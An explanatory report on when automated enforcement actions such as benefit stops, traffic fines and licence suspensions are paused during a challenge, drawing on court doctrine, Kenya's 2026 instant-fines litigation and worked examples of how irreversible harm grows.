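# Pausing automated enforcement while it is being challenged: when, by whom and for how long

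## What does it mean to pause an automated enforcement action?

Public authorities increasingly use software to fine drivers, stop welfare payments, collect debts and suspend licences. Each of these is an *enforcement action*, a step that imposes a burden on someone for an alleged breach, debt or loss of entitlement. That person can usually bring a *challenge*, a formal dispute made through a complaint, an internal review, an appeal or a lawsuit. Deciding a challenge takes much longer than the software takes to act. A *pause* suspends the enforcement action until someone decides the challenge. Agencies also speak of suspending a licence, an account or a benefit, but those suspensions are enforcement actions, which a pause would temporarily lift.

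An official who considers pausing an enforcement action decides only whether it should wait, not whether it was right (the *merits*). The official may therefore properly grant a pause to someone who later loses the challenge, or refuse one to someone who later wins.

### From data match to correction

In a hypothetical case, a woman receives a monthly housing benefit, and the agency that pays it uses software to check her declared income against payroll records.

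| Step | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data match | 1 March | The software finds a salary above the income limit |
| Decision | 2 March | The system ends her entitlement |
| Notice | 5 March | The agency sends a letter with the reason and the route to a review |
| Effect | 15 March | The monthly payment does not arrive |
| Challenge | 29 March | She requests a review and encloses her payslips |
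| Ruling | 30 September | The reviewer finds that her employer had entered a one-off payment as regular salary |
| Correction | 20 October | The agency restores the benefit and pays the arrears |

A pause would apply to the 199 days between the action taking effect and the ruling. A clear notice helps her challenge the action, and the ruling allows it to be corrected, but neither gets her paid in June. A pause from the day she filed would have covered 185 of the 199 days. Had she filed in the ten days between the notice and 15 March, when the action took effect, a pause could have kept the payment from stopping at all.

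The back payment in October covers part of her loss, but it does not restore her tenancy if her landlord ended it in July. *Irreversible harm* is the part of a harm that later correction, repayment or compensation does not undo. Courts use the term "irreparable harm". A *harm curve* plots irreversible harm against the length of the action or of the pause. Her curve might stay low for the first missed payment and jump when she is evicted.

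*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Australian administrative law handles most of these steps. Good practice is to warn a person and let her respond before making an adverse decision. She then receives notice of the decision and information about review, and she can request a statement of reasons. The agency itself usually conducts the first review, and an outside tribunal or a court may conduct a later one. If her challenge succeeds, a body that reviews the merits can make a new decision, whereas a court can only order the original decision maker to decide again.

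*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, on American states that used algorithms to make decisions about people. Some states did not tell people that a decision had been made, while others explained it inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal. Someone whose payments are stopped without notice finds out when the money fails to arrive, and by then the interval has already begun.

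A system can also remain uncorrected long after a court orders its replacement. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over algorithmic systems, including a suit over the formula Idaho used to set budgets under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. The plaintiffs won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully implemented it. A pause that ended on the day of the ruling would have left them unprotected during the delay.

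### Stays and injunctions

Lawyers have two instruments for pausing an action. A *stay* suspends a decision or order, so nobody can rely on it as authority to act while the stay lasts. An *injunction* orders a party to do something or not to do it.

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court had to distinguish a stay from an injunction. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, faced removal from the United States and asked a federal appeals court to stay his removal order while it considered his case. A 1996 statute forbade courts to "enjoin" a removal unless the person showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the law prohibited it. The government argued that a stay was a form of injunction, so Nken had to meet this standard. The majority disagreed, reasoning that an injunction governs a party's conduct, while a stay temporarily suspends the source of the authority to act. Justice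 Alito, in dissent, pointed out that a stay still bars officials from removing the applicant, and the majority accepted that the practical effect can be the same.

The distinction between a stay and an injunction matters in practice when enforcement is automated. A stay of the benefit decision removes the legal basis for withholding the money, but the money isn't released until somebody changes the record in the payment system. An injunction can name the party who must change it. "Pause" covers both, as well as a suspension that the agency orders itself.

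A pause can begin automatically or on request, and the same immigration law has used both. Until the 1996 statute, serving a petition for review stayed the deportation of most applicants unless the court directed otherwise. This was an *automatic pause*, which follows from filing the challenge without a separate decision. Lawyers call it suspensive effect. There was a strong reason for it at the time, because courts could no longer review a deportation order once the person had left the country. Congress then allowed review to continue after departure and ended the automatic stay. Since then, applicants have needed a *pause on request*, which someone must ask for and a decider must grant.

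### The two errors

Suppose that the woman in the example asks for a pause on 29 March. The reviewer has her payslips and the payroll file, which disagree, and has not yet had time to find out why. If the reviewer refuses and the woman later wins, a *wrongful action* (an enforcement action that the challenge would show to be wrong) has run for six months. If the reviewer agrees and the woman later loses, the result is a *wrongful pause* (the pause of an enforcement action that turns out to have been right), and the agency has paid six months of benefit that it may never recover. Not answering the request carries the same risk as refusing it, because the payments stay stopped.

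Courts have long described this dilemma. *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Jamaica, explains it particularly clearly. Lord Hoffmann rejected the idea that an interim order merely preserves the status quo, since "it is of course impossible to stop the world pending trial". An order has consequences for the party it restrains and for others. A court therefore has to predict which course is likely to cause the least irreparable harm, and courts have developed tests for doing so.

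*Olint* also involved a wrongful pause, but between private parties. A bank had decided to close a company's accounts on 14 January 2008. The company faced press allegations of running a Ponzi scheme and had not produced its audited accounts. Three days before the closure, it obtained an injunction without telling the bank. A judge refused to continue the injunction in April, but in July the Court of Appeal granted a new one until trial. In January 2009 the Privy Council restored the judge's refusal because it found no issue that deserved a trial. For six months the bank had been forced to serve a customer whose case the judges thought hopeless.

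Commercial courts reduce the harm from this error by making the applicant promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified. According to Ogier's *The price of an interlocutory injunction* (2022), a law firm's note on a later Privy Council ruling, the period of loss runs from the date of the injunction to the judgment on the substantive dispute. Losses from a wrongful pause therefore build up over much the same period as losses from a wrongful action. The promise works poorly in public enforcement because a person whose benefit has just stopped has nothing to back it with.

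The harm from wrongly refusing or wrongly granting a pause varies enormously. *Preserving the subject matter*, a *Litigation Letter* note on a case about a dam in Belize, gives a death sentence as the most obvious reason for a court to have interim powers, because without a stay, success on appeal would be worthless. At the other extreme, waiting harms third parties. Pi and colleagues describe organisations that appealed a regulator's fine and continued the contested practice during the appeal.

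Requiring near-certainty before any pause does not resolve the dilemma, for a reason the Supreme Court identified in *Nken*. A court that grants a stay only on clear and convincing evidence has in effect already decided the merits in a hurry, so the stay no longer gives it time to think.

It would help to know how often the actions are wrong. The obvious measure is the *overturn rate*, the share of decided challenges in which the decider reverses the enforcement action. If 100 of 1,000 people challenge a benefit stop and 40 win, the rate is 40 per cent, but the other 900 cases remain unexamined. Those people may not have challenged because the agency was right, or because they found the process too daunting. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues discuss, 245 chose not to appeal against a moderation decision, and some of them said they did not know how or expected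 no reply. Benefit claimants are in a different position from platform users, but the same reasons could easily stop them from challenging a decision.

### What automation changes

Officials made mistakes and appeals took a long time well before agencies automated anything, but automation changes the size of the problem and some of its structure.

Volume and speed come first because they lengthen the interval itself. If a system issues 10,000 penalties a week, people challenge 5 per cent of them, and an appeals office can decide 100 cases a week, the backlog grows by 400 cases every week. Someone who files after ten weeks joins a queue of 4,000 and waits about 40 weeks for a ruling, even though the software issued her penalty as quickly as the first. An agency that automates its decisions without changing its appeals office can produce this result even with an ordinary error rate. Traffic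 fines, which Kenya has automated, can easily reach such volumes.

Software also repeats its faults. One official's misreading of a payslip is little evidence of a mistake in the next file. But if the benefit system in the example treats every one-off payment as salary, it will stop the payments of everyone who received back pay that month, and a ruling for one of them is evidence about all the others. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Pi and colleagues recount, the algorithm treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, writes that thousands of families fell into debt as a result and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. Yet a challenge usually concerns only one person. In Arkansas, where an algorithm cut home-care hours for nearly half of the recipients, the state made exceptions for individual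 plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit.

A third change is that one entry in a database can set off further steps without a new decision. Once the woman's record shows that her entitlement has ended, a second program may classify her earlier payments as a debt, and a third may start deducting that debt from her wages. Each step adds a burden, and she may have to challenge each one separately unless the pause covers it.

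Finally, often no official has looked at the case, and an official's name on the file is weak evidence that anyone did. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) attaches special safeguards to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Palmiotto argues that this category misses most real systems, which sort and flag cases for officials. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that placed visa applicants in three risk levels, with nationality as a factor. When campaigners challenged it, the department replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. The Dutch system did not take the final decisions either.

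If no person reviewed the case before the automated action, the challenge leads to the first human review, and the person affected bears the burden of the action before that review takes place. This is a reason to pause more readily, but it does not show that the action is likely to be wrong. A speed camera with a sound calibration record may well be more reliable than a tired officer at the roadside.

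### The gap in research on contestability

Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have written a fair amount about *contestability*, the ability to dispute an algorithmic decision. Most of this work concerns decisions that have already been made. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every contestable system should come with a formal specification of the rules it must obey, so that a reviewer can check afterwards whether a decision complied. The paper also considers checking every decision before it takes effect, which would prevent some wrongful actions, but warns of the expense and the loss of speed. It does not discuss what happens to the affected person during the review.

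Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They call it backward-looking, and the remedies they list are review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure, but not a pause. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the weaker kind, which shows a serious possibility of error. A legislator could also pause enforcement once that threshold is met, although Huang and Grote do not propose this.

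Legal safeguards also tend to provide for review of a decision without suspending it in the meantime. The GDPR's minimum safeguards are human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision, but not suspension. The features of Australian law that Lyons and colleagues recommend as a model for designers cover notice, reasons, review and remedies, again without interim suspension. Australian courts and tribunals may well have the power to suspend a decision, but a designer who followed the list would not think to build in a pause. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as a credible second look and recommends separate appeal units, escalation to an outside body and a public register of outcomes. All of these would improve the ruling, but it could still come too late.

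Pi and colleagues come closer to examining the interval, because their study follows disputes over time. They count delay among the tactics of the institutions under challenge and observe that denial shifts time and expense onto the people who complain. Some disputes ended within the year, such as the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, where the harm was immediate and a substitute was available. The study's 43 cases come largely from incidents that drew public attention, so they cannot show how long an ordinary claimant waits.

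*The urban right to AI* (2026), on the governance of AI in public space, proposes letting residents contest the use of a system beyond its agreed scope and request a pause pending review. Its separate procedure for disputing a specific output offers a review of the data and the interpretation, but no pause. Someone with a wrong fine or a stopped benefit is nearly always disputing an output, so they could rarely request a pause under this proposal.

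Judges are unlikely to make up for this omission. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to end in negotiation with the decision maker, without reaching a court. No judge will receive a request for a stay in those disputes, so any pause has to come from the agency or from a rule that makes it automatic.

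## What happened when Kenya's automated traffic fines were challenged?

In March 2026 Kenya's National Transport and Safety Authority (NTSA), the state agency that regulates road transport, began fining motorists by text message. Petitioners challenged the fines in court within a day. Over the next nine months, judges and a tribunal repeatedly ruled on whether to pause the fines, reaching different decisions, sometimes in the same week.

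| Date in 2026 | Decider | What the order stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | High Court, Nairobi | Nothing | – |
| 12 March | High Court, Nairobi (Justice Mwamuye) | All automated traffic penalties | Decision on the petition |
| 29 May | High Court, Nairobi (Justice Mwamuye) | Nothing, but NTSA had to record every payment | No end date reported |
| 29 May | High Court, Kerugoya (Justice Kizito) | A partnership that included the automated fines system | A hearing of both sides, later 26 November |
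| 2 December | Transport Licensing Appeals Board Tribunal | Loss of driving licences over unpaid fines | A hearing on 9 December |

### The launch and the first halt

NTSA announced on 9 March that its Instant Fines Traffic Management System was live. Cameras on major roads in Nairobi detected offences, and the system texted a fine to the motorist. The process "operates without human intervention", according to the public notice quoted in Nairobi Leo's *High Court Blocks NTSA From Implementing Instant Fines System* (2026). Motorists had seven days to pay at branches of KCB, a commercial bank. After that, according to The Standard's *How NTSA's new instant fines will affect motorists*, unpaid fines accrued interest and NTSA locked motorists out of its online services until they cleared the fine. The lockout could hurt more than the interest, because people use those services to renew licences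 and transfer vehicle ownership, as HapaKenya's *The NTSA instant fine system is unconstitutional* (2026), an opinion piece on a Kenyan blog, points out.

Kennedy Maingi Mutwiri, a motorist, asked the High Court to stop the system. He argued that traffic offences are criminal under Kenya's Traffic Act, so only a court can find someone guilty of one, and that the seven-day deadline discourages people from going to court. Capital FM's *High Court Declines to Halt NTSA’s Instant Traffic Fines System* (2026) reports that he also objected that motorists received no prior notice, hearing or reasons, and that the fixed amounts left no room for mitigating circumstances. On 10 March the court declined to halt the fines while the case was pending. It told Mutwiri to serve his petition on the respondents and listed the case for 9 April, more than three weeks after the first fines would fall due.

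Two days later another petition succeeded. The lawyer Shadrack Wambui and the group Sheria Mtaani also argued that NTSA was taking over the work of the courts and presuming guilt. According to HapaKenya's *High Court stops the NTSA instant fine system amid constitutional concerns* (2026), they added that the cameras lacked data protection safeguards, that NTSA had not properly consulted the public and that the money went to a commercial bank instead of the judiciary's accounts. Justice Bahati Mwamuye issued a conservatory order, which Kenyan courts use to freeze a matter while they consider a constitutional petition. It barred NTSA, the state's lawyers and KCB from "issuing, generating, demanding, or enforcing" automated traffic penalties until the court decided the case. He wanted the case decided within 90 days, by 10 June.

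The two petitions overlapped heavily, and the press reports don't explain why the outcomes differed. The judge in Mutwiri's case wanted the authority to have the papers first. Justice Mwamuye evidently did not wait for that, since he directed Wambui to serve the papers along with the order he had just made.

NTSA asked the court to lift its order of 12 March. On 25 March, according to Capital FM's *High Court Blocks NTSA Bid to Lift Instant Fines Orders* (2026), the court refused to consider the request without hearing all parties, because it affected the public interest and substantive rights. That reason is sound, but it applied equally to the original order, which stopped NTSA's whole system after the court had heard only one side. The court extended the order in April.

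### The authority's case

NTSA's Director General, Nashon Kondiwa, argued that keeping humans out of the process protects motorists. An officer who stops a driver at the roadside can press for a bribe, or the driver can offer one. KDRTV's *High Court Declines to Suspend New Camera-Based Instant Traffic Fines System* (2026) quotes him as saying, "By digitising the process, we remove human negotiation." He also said that motorists can use the cameras' photographs to contest a fine, and denied that the aim was to collect money.

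His other argument was road deaths. By 16 November the transport ministry had counted 4,613 in 2026, up nearly 9 per cent from 4,238 in the same period of 2025. These figures come from The Rio Times' *Kenya Tribunal Pauses 300,000 Licence Bans* (2026), which the outlet's automated newsroom produced, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, every month without effective enforcement matters, although any estimate of how many deaths the fines could prevent depends on the evidence about speed cameras. Kondiwa did not claim that fines would be enough. The Standard reported that in November he also called for investment in roads and public education, and said 290 accident black spots still had to be fixed.

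The bribery argument is a good reason to let a camera detect the offence and software send the notice, but it doesn't justify imposing interest and a lockout before anyone has heard the motorist's defence. The photographs may settle whether a car was speeding, but they are less useful for deciding a case where the owner had lent the car to someone else or where, as some motorists complained, the speed limit was poorly signposted.

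### A revised scheme and two orders

On 28 May, NTSA announced that a redesigned system for minor traffic offences would start on 1 June under sections 117 and 117A of the Traffic Act. KDRTV's *NTSA Rolls Out New Traffic Fines System for Minor Offences* (2026) describes the planned process. A police officer or a camera detects the offence, and the driver or registered owner receives a notice with the details, the penalty and a deadline. The recipient can then admit the offence and pay, or dispute it in court. Courts can still reduce or refund a penalty, and they can impose a harsher one on people who ignore the notice.

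If the scheme works as NTSA described it, disputing a notice has much the same effect as an automatic pause, because the motorist pays nothing until a magistrate has ruled. HapaKenya's opinion piece says the High Court had already demanded that motorists have this choice when it suspended earlier instant fines in 2016 and 2020. NTSA said that it had consulted the police, the judiciary and the public prosecutor this time, and that the scheme would relieve congestion in the courts. It will do so only if very few people dispute their notices. In November NTSA reported 1.7 million violations in 30 days. If each led to a notice and one recipient in a hundred went to court, magistrates would receive 17,000 additional cases a month.

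Wilberforce Akello challenged the new scheme anyway. He argued that NTSA has no mandate to collect penalties without a court and that motorists still had to pay before they could put their case to a magistrate. His petition again came before Justice Mwamuye, who this time did not stop the fines. According to The Standard's *Judge orders NTSA to keep audit trail of instant fines* (2026), he ordered NTSA to keep a schedule of "each and every payment" under the contested system and called both sides to a hearing on whether to halt it.

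The record-keeping order is an unusual compromise that places little burden on the authority and leaves the deterrent in place. If the scheme is later struck down, NTSA can use the schedule of who paid how much to refund people without each of them having to find a receipt and file a claim. No penalty on the list exceeded KSh10,000, and the penalty for using a phone while driving was KSh2,000, so for most motorists a refund would probably undo most of the harm. The order does not help people who cannot pay and suffer the consequences of not paying.

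Press reports date both this order and a very different one, from the High Court in Kerugoya, Kirinyaga County, to 29 May, the day after NTSA's notice. In the Kerugoya case, the Road Safety Association of Kenya, a lobby group, had challenged the contract behind the technology, a 21-year partnership between NTSA and a consortium led by Pesa Print. The contract covered new driving licences at KSh3,050 each and a nationwide system of fines linked to each driver's licence profile. According to KBC's *High Court blocks smart driving licence, instant traffic fines rollout* (2026), the association argued that NTSA's board had never authorised the deal, that the public had no say in it and that NTSA had bought directly from the supplier despite the Auditor General's concerns.

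Justice Kizito suspended the partnership, including the "automated fines system", until he had heard both sides. Gichigi (2026), in *Court suspends NTSA, Pesa Print smart driving licence deal*, concluded that the order froze the instant fines. But the order's wording ties the fines system to the partnership, and NTSA had announced the June scheme as an exercise of powers under the Traffic Act. A fine based on an officer's report, or on a camera that Pesa Print had not supplied, might therefore fall outside the order. The two judges did not formally contradict each other, because they were hearing different petitions. But a motorist who received a text message in June could read in one newspaper that the fines were in operation and in another that a court had stopped them.

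### Did the fines stop?

The Standard reported that motorists had begun paying fines in the first week of the June scheme. By then the Kerugoya order was already a few days old. On 28 July Justice Nyaundi, in Nairobi, extended that order to 26 November, the day she was due to rule. Gitonga reports in *NTSA and DG Kondiwa sued for contempt over defying orders* that NTSA and Kondiwa faced an application in August for contempt of court, the offence of disobeying a judge. The application alleged that NTSA had kept issuing fines despite the suspension. Later coverage mentions no ruling on it.

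NTSA officials have given accounts that are hard to reconcile. Andrew Kiplagat, its director of road safety, said on television in early October that the instant fines programme was "not happening" because of court cases. He hoped to resume by 26 November, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a syndicated Capital FM report of 6 October. But on 26 November Kondiwa threatened to act against motorists who had neither paid their instant fines nor complained about them, and he said there were hundreds of thousands of these motorists. The March system is unlikely to have produced all those fines, because it ran for only three days before the court halted it.

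The Road Safety Association's chairman, David Kiarie, claims that NTSA issued the tickets while the Kerugoya order was in force and is trying to collect about KSh30 billion through them. At the maximum penalty of KSh10,000, that would take three million fines. That many is conceivable with 1.7 million violations recorded a month, but a recorded violation is not yet a fine, and Kiarie's figure remains an allegation.

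On this evidence, NTSA very probably issued fines in some form after 29 May. It is less clear whether this broke the order, because that depends on whether the fines came from the suspended partnership. Kiplagat may have meant only the camera programme, which he said was still to return, while notices under the June framework continued. The schedule of payments that Justice Mwamuye ordered would largely settle the matter, if NTSA has kept it.

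The status of his 12 March order is also uncertain. It was worded broadly enough to cover any traffic penalty produced by an automated system, not just the March scheme, and was to last until the court had decided Wambui's petition. Reports of the later disputes mention neither a judgment on that petition nor an order lifting the pause. The Standard in June treated the March order as a ruling on NTSA's "initial attempt", and the judge who had made it let the revised scheme run. In December the association relied on the Kerugoya order instead. This suggests that the people involved no longer regarded the March order as an obstacle to the new fines, though nobody appears to have said so publicly.

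### From unpaid fines to lost licences

In late November the High Court dismissed the Road Safety Association's case to stop the instant fines. KBC (2026) reports the dismissal in one sentence, without giving the judge, the exact date or the grounds. It may well be the ruling that Justice Nyaundi had scheduled for 26 November, since the applicant and the timing match.

The same day, at the launch of a campaign against road deaths over the December holidays, Kondiwa said that NTSA would suspend at least 300,000 driving licences. The Standard reported that this would happen within seven days, whereas Pulse Kenya's *NTSA moves to suspend driving licenses over unpaid traffic fines* (2026) distinguishes the overall plan from a first batch of at least 30,000 suspensions for speeding. NTSA had already suspended 15,000 licences in the previous month, mostly those of commercial drivers. To get a licence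 back, a driver would have to resolve the fine and pass a new driving test.

Motorists who had faced a fine of a few thousand shillings now faced a driving ban, which would stop bus and lorry drivers from working. Kondiwa responded that the people targeted had ignored their chance to pay or complain. Some no doubt had, but others may never have seen the text message, or may have reasonably ignored it because they believed newspaper reports that a court had stopped the fines.

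The association and a private citizen went to the Transport Licensing Appeals Board Tribunal, which hears appeals against NTSA's licensing decisions. They questioned NTSA's notices of 27 March and 28 May and argued that the suspensions conflicted with the Kerugoya order. On 2 December the tribunal, chaired by Adrian Kamotho Njenga, issued a temporary injunction after hearing only the applicants. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), another Capital FM report, the injunction barred NTSA from suspending or revoking any driving licence over unpaid instant fines. KBC reports that it covered only fines from May to November. The tribunal gave NTSA five days from service to respond and set the hearing for 9 December. As of the latest reports, on 3 December, NTSA had not publicly responded, and it was unclear whether drivers who had already lost their licences would get them back.

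### Questions for any system of pauses

The injunction left the fines in place and stopped only the penalty for not paying them. That may be a sensible place to intervene, because a refund can make up for a fine more easily than for weeks without work. But NTSA is concerned that dangerous drivers will stay on the road, where they could cause deaths that no later ruling can reverse. Whoever decides whether to pause enforcement therefore needs a way to judge how quickly each kind of harm grows and how much of it will remain after the ruling.

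It is also unclear who should make that judgement. In March a single judge stopped the system for every motorist in the country, two days after the court had refused to. In December two applicants won protection for at least 300,000 people, most of whom had probably never heard of the case. A motorist with a strong individual defence, such as a stolen number plate, had no similarly quick way to get a single fine paused.

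The effect of an order can depend heavily on which step it names. The Kerugoya order suspended a contract, and months later the parties were still arguing about whether text messages should have stopped.

The order lasted 181 days. On the day it was due to expire, NTSA announced mass suspensions over fines that, according to the association, had built up while the order was in force. Motorists who had relied on the order had a week to deal with the fines. A pause that ends this way can leave people worse off than if they had paid at the start, unless someone decides in advance what happens to the fines, interest and deadlines that accumulate during it.

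## When is a harm hard to reverse, and how does it grow?

A lorry driver who wins back a suspended licence has still lost weeks of earnings, but a court may well not treat that loss as irreparable harm.

### Why lost money usually does not count

The Supreme Court of Canada defined irreparable harm in *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1994), in which tobacco companies wanted to delay new rules on cigarette packets. Harm is irreparable if it cannot be measured in money or cannot be cured, usually because the injured party cannot collect damages from the other side. The definition depends on the nature of the harm, not its size, so a company that loses millions and can sue for them has not suffered irreparable harm.

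The US Supreme Court applied the same idea to a person's livelihood in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). Jeanne Murray, a probationary employee of a federal agency, asked a court to stop her dismissal while she appealed it. The justices held that her lost earnings and damaged reputation fell far short of irreparable harm. They added in a footnote that having few savings or trouble finding other work would not normally change this, because most people who lose their jobs face those problems.

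Without a rule of this kind, nearly every challenger would qualify for a pause, because nearly every enforcement action costs somebody money. But the rule assumes that the person can afford to wait. If two people each miss 2,000 in wages and later receive 2,000 in back pay, the one who had to borrow in the meantime still owes interest, while the one who lived on savings does not. In the United States, the borrower often cannot recover that interest from the agency, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people usually challenge federal agencies, does not provide for money damages.

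### Food, work, health care, liberty and housing

Courts make exceptions when the money pays for something a person cannot go without in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court explained that someone who is entitled to aid may have nothing to live on if they lose it before the dispute is resolved.

Paying withheld food benefits later, even in full, does not replace the meals people missed. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would pay no November benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps 42 million people buy groceries. A district court ordered it to pay, and the government asked a federal appeals court to put that order on hold. The judges refused on 9 November. Their ruling, *Rhode Island State Council of Churches v. Rollins* (FindLaw,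 2025), relied on sworn statements about what "even a short suspension" would do. A pregnant mother in Georgia was skipping meals to feed her son, and a working grandfather in Massachusetts expected to eat twice a day instead of three times. The government did not dispute any of this.

The dispute was about a gap in funding, and nobody had accused the recipients of an overpayment, so we can learn from it how judges view the harm but little about how they would treat a contested entitlement. It also shows how much evidence a court may expect. Charities, cities and a trade union brought the case and gathered the statements, whereas a claimant whose payments a computer has stopped must usually prove the same kind of harm quickly and alone.

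Judges have been less generous about driving licences, where a harm can be irreversible and still be too small to justify a pause. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a truck driver's licence under a points system without first giving him a hearing. The US Supreme Court accepted that a driver who wins later is not made whole, but it allowed the revocation. It considered a licence less vital than payments someone needs to subsist, and it gave weight to road safety and to Illinois's special provisions for hardship and commercial drivers.

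The courts' reasoning is simpler for medical care and housing. In *Beltran v. Myers* (1982), a federal appeals court found a risk of irreparable injury because a California rule on Medicaid eligibility could deny people needed treatment. In *McNeill v. New York City Housing Authority* (1989), a federal court in New York reached the same conclusion about eviction and a realistic prospect of homelessness. *Hernandez v. Sessions* (2017) concerned immigrants who stayed in detention because they could not afford bail, and the appeals court held that damages cannot make up for unlawful detention.

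Deportation is harder to classify. In *Nken* (2009), the Supreme Court said that removal is a serious burden but not automatically irreparable, because people who win their case after leaving can return. The Court relied on the government's description of how it handled those returns. In 2012 the government told the Court in a letter that it was not confident the process had worked as consistently as the judgment implied. For three years, judges had refused stays based on a remedy that may often have failed. An agency that calls its action reversible should be able to say how many people have had it reversed and how long that took.

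For five common enforcement actions, the loss divides as follows:

| Enforcement action | What a later correction restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The amount paid | Interest on money borrowed to pay it |
| Benefit stop | The missed payments | Skipped meals, bank charges, a lost home |
| Licence suspension | The right to drive | Unearned wages, perhaps the job |
| End of health coverage | Coverage, and sometimes old bills | Treatment that came too late or never |
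| Detention | Freedom | The time in custody |

### Four ways in which harm grows

The harms in the right-hand column build up faster for some people than for others. How much a pause can achieve depends on how the harm grows over time, and four patterns are common.

Sometimes nearly all the harm happens at once. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched his licence photograph to a picture from a shop's security camera. They held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in a settlement in 2024, but that could not undo the arrest, which his family had watched. Because the harm occurred almost immediately and then grew little, a pause the next day would have been of little use, and only a check before the arrest could have prevented it.

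Harm can also grow steadily. A bus driver in Kenya who loses a licence misses out on roughly the same earnings each working day, so the loss is about twice as large if a ruling comes after 40 days instead of 20. A late pause still helps, because it prevents further lost earnings on the remaining days. The loss may stop growing at a steady rate if the employer eventually hires someone else.

Fees and interest can make a harm grow. Sanchez and Kambhampati (2018), in *How Chicago Ticket Debt Sends Black Motorists Into Bankruptcy*, investigated the city's $200 ticket for driving without a vehicle sticker. A late penalty doubled it to $400, and a 22 per cent collection charge raised it to $488. Chicago could cancel all of this if it found that the ticket was wrong, so the official debt may be entirely reversible. A private loan taken out to pay the city is harder to reverse, because the lender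 has no reason to waive the interest if the ticket turns out to be a mistake. If a motorist borrows $400 at 5 per cent a week, compounded, the interest comes to about $191 after eight weeks and $473 after sixteen, so doubling the wait multiplies the interest by about two and a half.

Harm is most dangerous when it stays low and then jumps at a deadline. Eubanks (2018) describes such a case in *Automating Inequality*, a book about automated decisions on poor Americans. Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid coverage because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. Indiana, which had automated much of its welfare administration, ended her benefits. She died on 1 March 2009, and the next day she won her appeal. The case shows that an appeal can succeed completely but too late to restore anything to the person who brought it. Because her illness was terminal, the case does not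 show that losing her benefits caused her death.

### One household over eight weeks

For most households, the harm from a stopped benefit will grow in more than one of these ways. Suppose a family receives 100 a week, in any currency, until a system wrongly ends the payments. The missed benefit grows by 100 a week, and the agency will repay it in full if the family wins, but the irreversible harm grows differently.

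| End of week | Missed benefit, repaid after a win | Irreversible harm so far | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 60 | Overdraft charges |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | A short-term loan, a late fee on the electricity bill |
| 6 | 600 | 450 | More interest, lost shifts after the car breaks down |
| 7 | 700 | 700 | A second loan |
| 8 | 800 | 6,000 | The family loses its tenancy |

The 6,000 is the 700 that had built up by week 7, plus 1,100 for moving and storage, 1,200 for temporary lodging and 3,000 for a year of rent that is 250 a month higher. The family will pay the extra rent over the following twelve months, but the curve includes all of it in week 8 because from then on a successful challenge can no longer prevent it. The figure leaves out some harms, such as a child's change of school.

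If the family wins at the end of week 4, back payment covers 400 of the 600 it has lost, or two thirds. If it wins at the end of week 8, back payment covers 800 of 6,800, less than an eighth. The agency pays what it owes in both cases, and its accounts would show a difference of only 400 between the two corrected errors, although the family's uncompensated loss is 200 in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

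Most of the harm comes in the eighth week, which costs 5,300, more than seven times as much as the first seven weeks together. A weekly average of 750 would therefore badly mislead anyone deciding about a pause. It would put the loss by week 2 at 1,500, when the real figure is 60, and would make each extra week of waiting look about equally costly. A pause at the end of week 7 that restored the payments and persuaded the landlord to wait would avoid the 5,300 loss, but a pause in week 9 would be too late to prevent any of the 6,000 total.

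Averaging over many families can also hide the jump. Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 similar families, whose eviction dates fall evenly over ten weeks. Each week 100 of them lose 5,300 each, so the average loss across all 1,000 rises steadily by 530 a week. An analyst who saw only that average might conclude that no particular week matters, although for each family the week of its eviction matters more than all the others. A caseworker could find out which week that is from the landlord's letter.

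Losing a home is a realistic example of the jump. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) compares otherwise similar tenants in New York and Chicago, where courts assign eviction cases more or less at random to judges or courtrooms, some stricter than others. An eviction order increased homelessness and hospital visits and reduced earnings and access to credit over the next two years. The study measures the effect on tenants whose cases could have gone either way, and perhaps few of those cases began with a stopped benefit. It therefore supports the existence of the jump but not the invented figure of 6,000.

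### Canada's impact levels

Some governments already require officials to grade how reversible an automated decision is. In Canada, federal departments must complete a questionnaire at the start of a project and again before a system goes into use. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of May 2026, 65 questions about risk can yield up to 169 points. The percentage score places the system in one of four levels:

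| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

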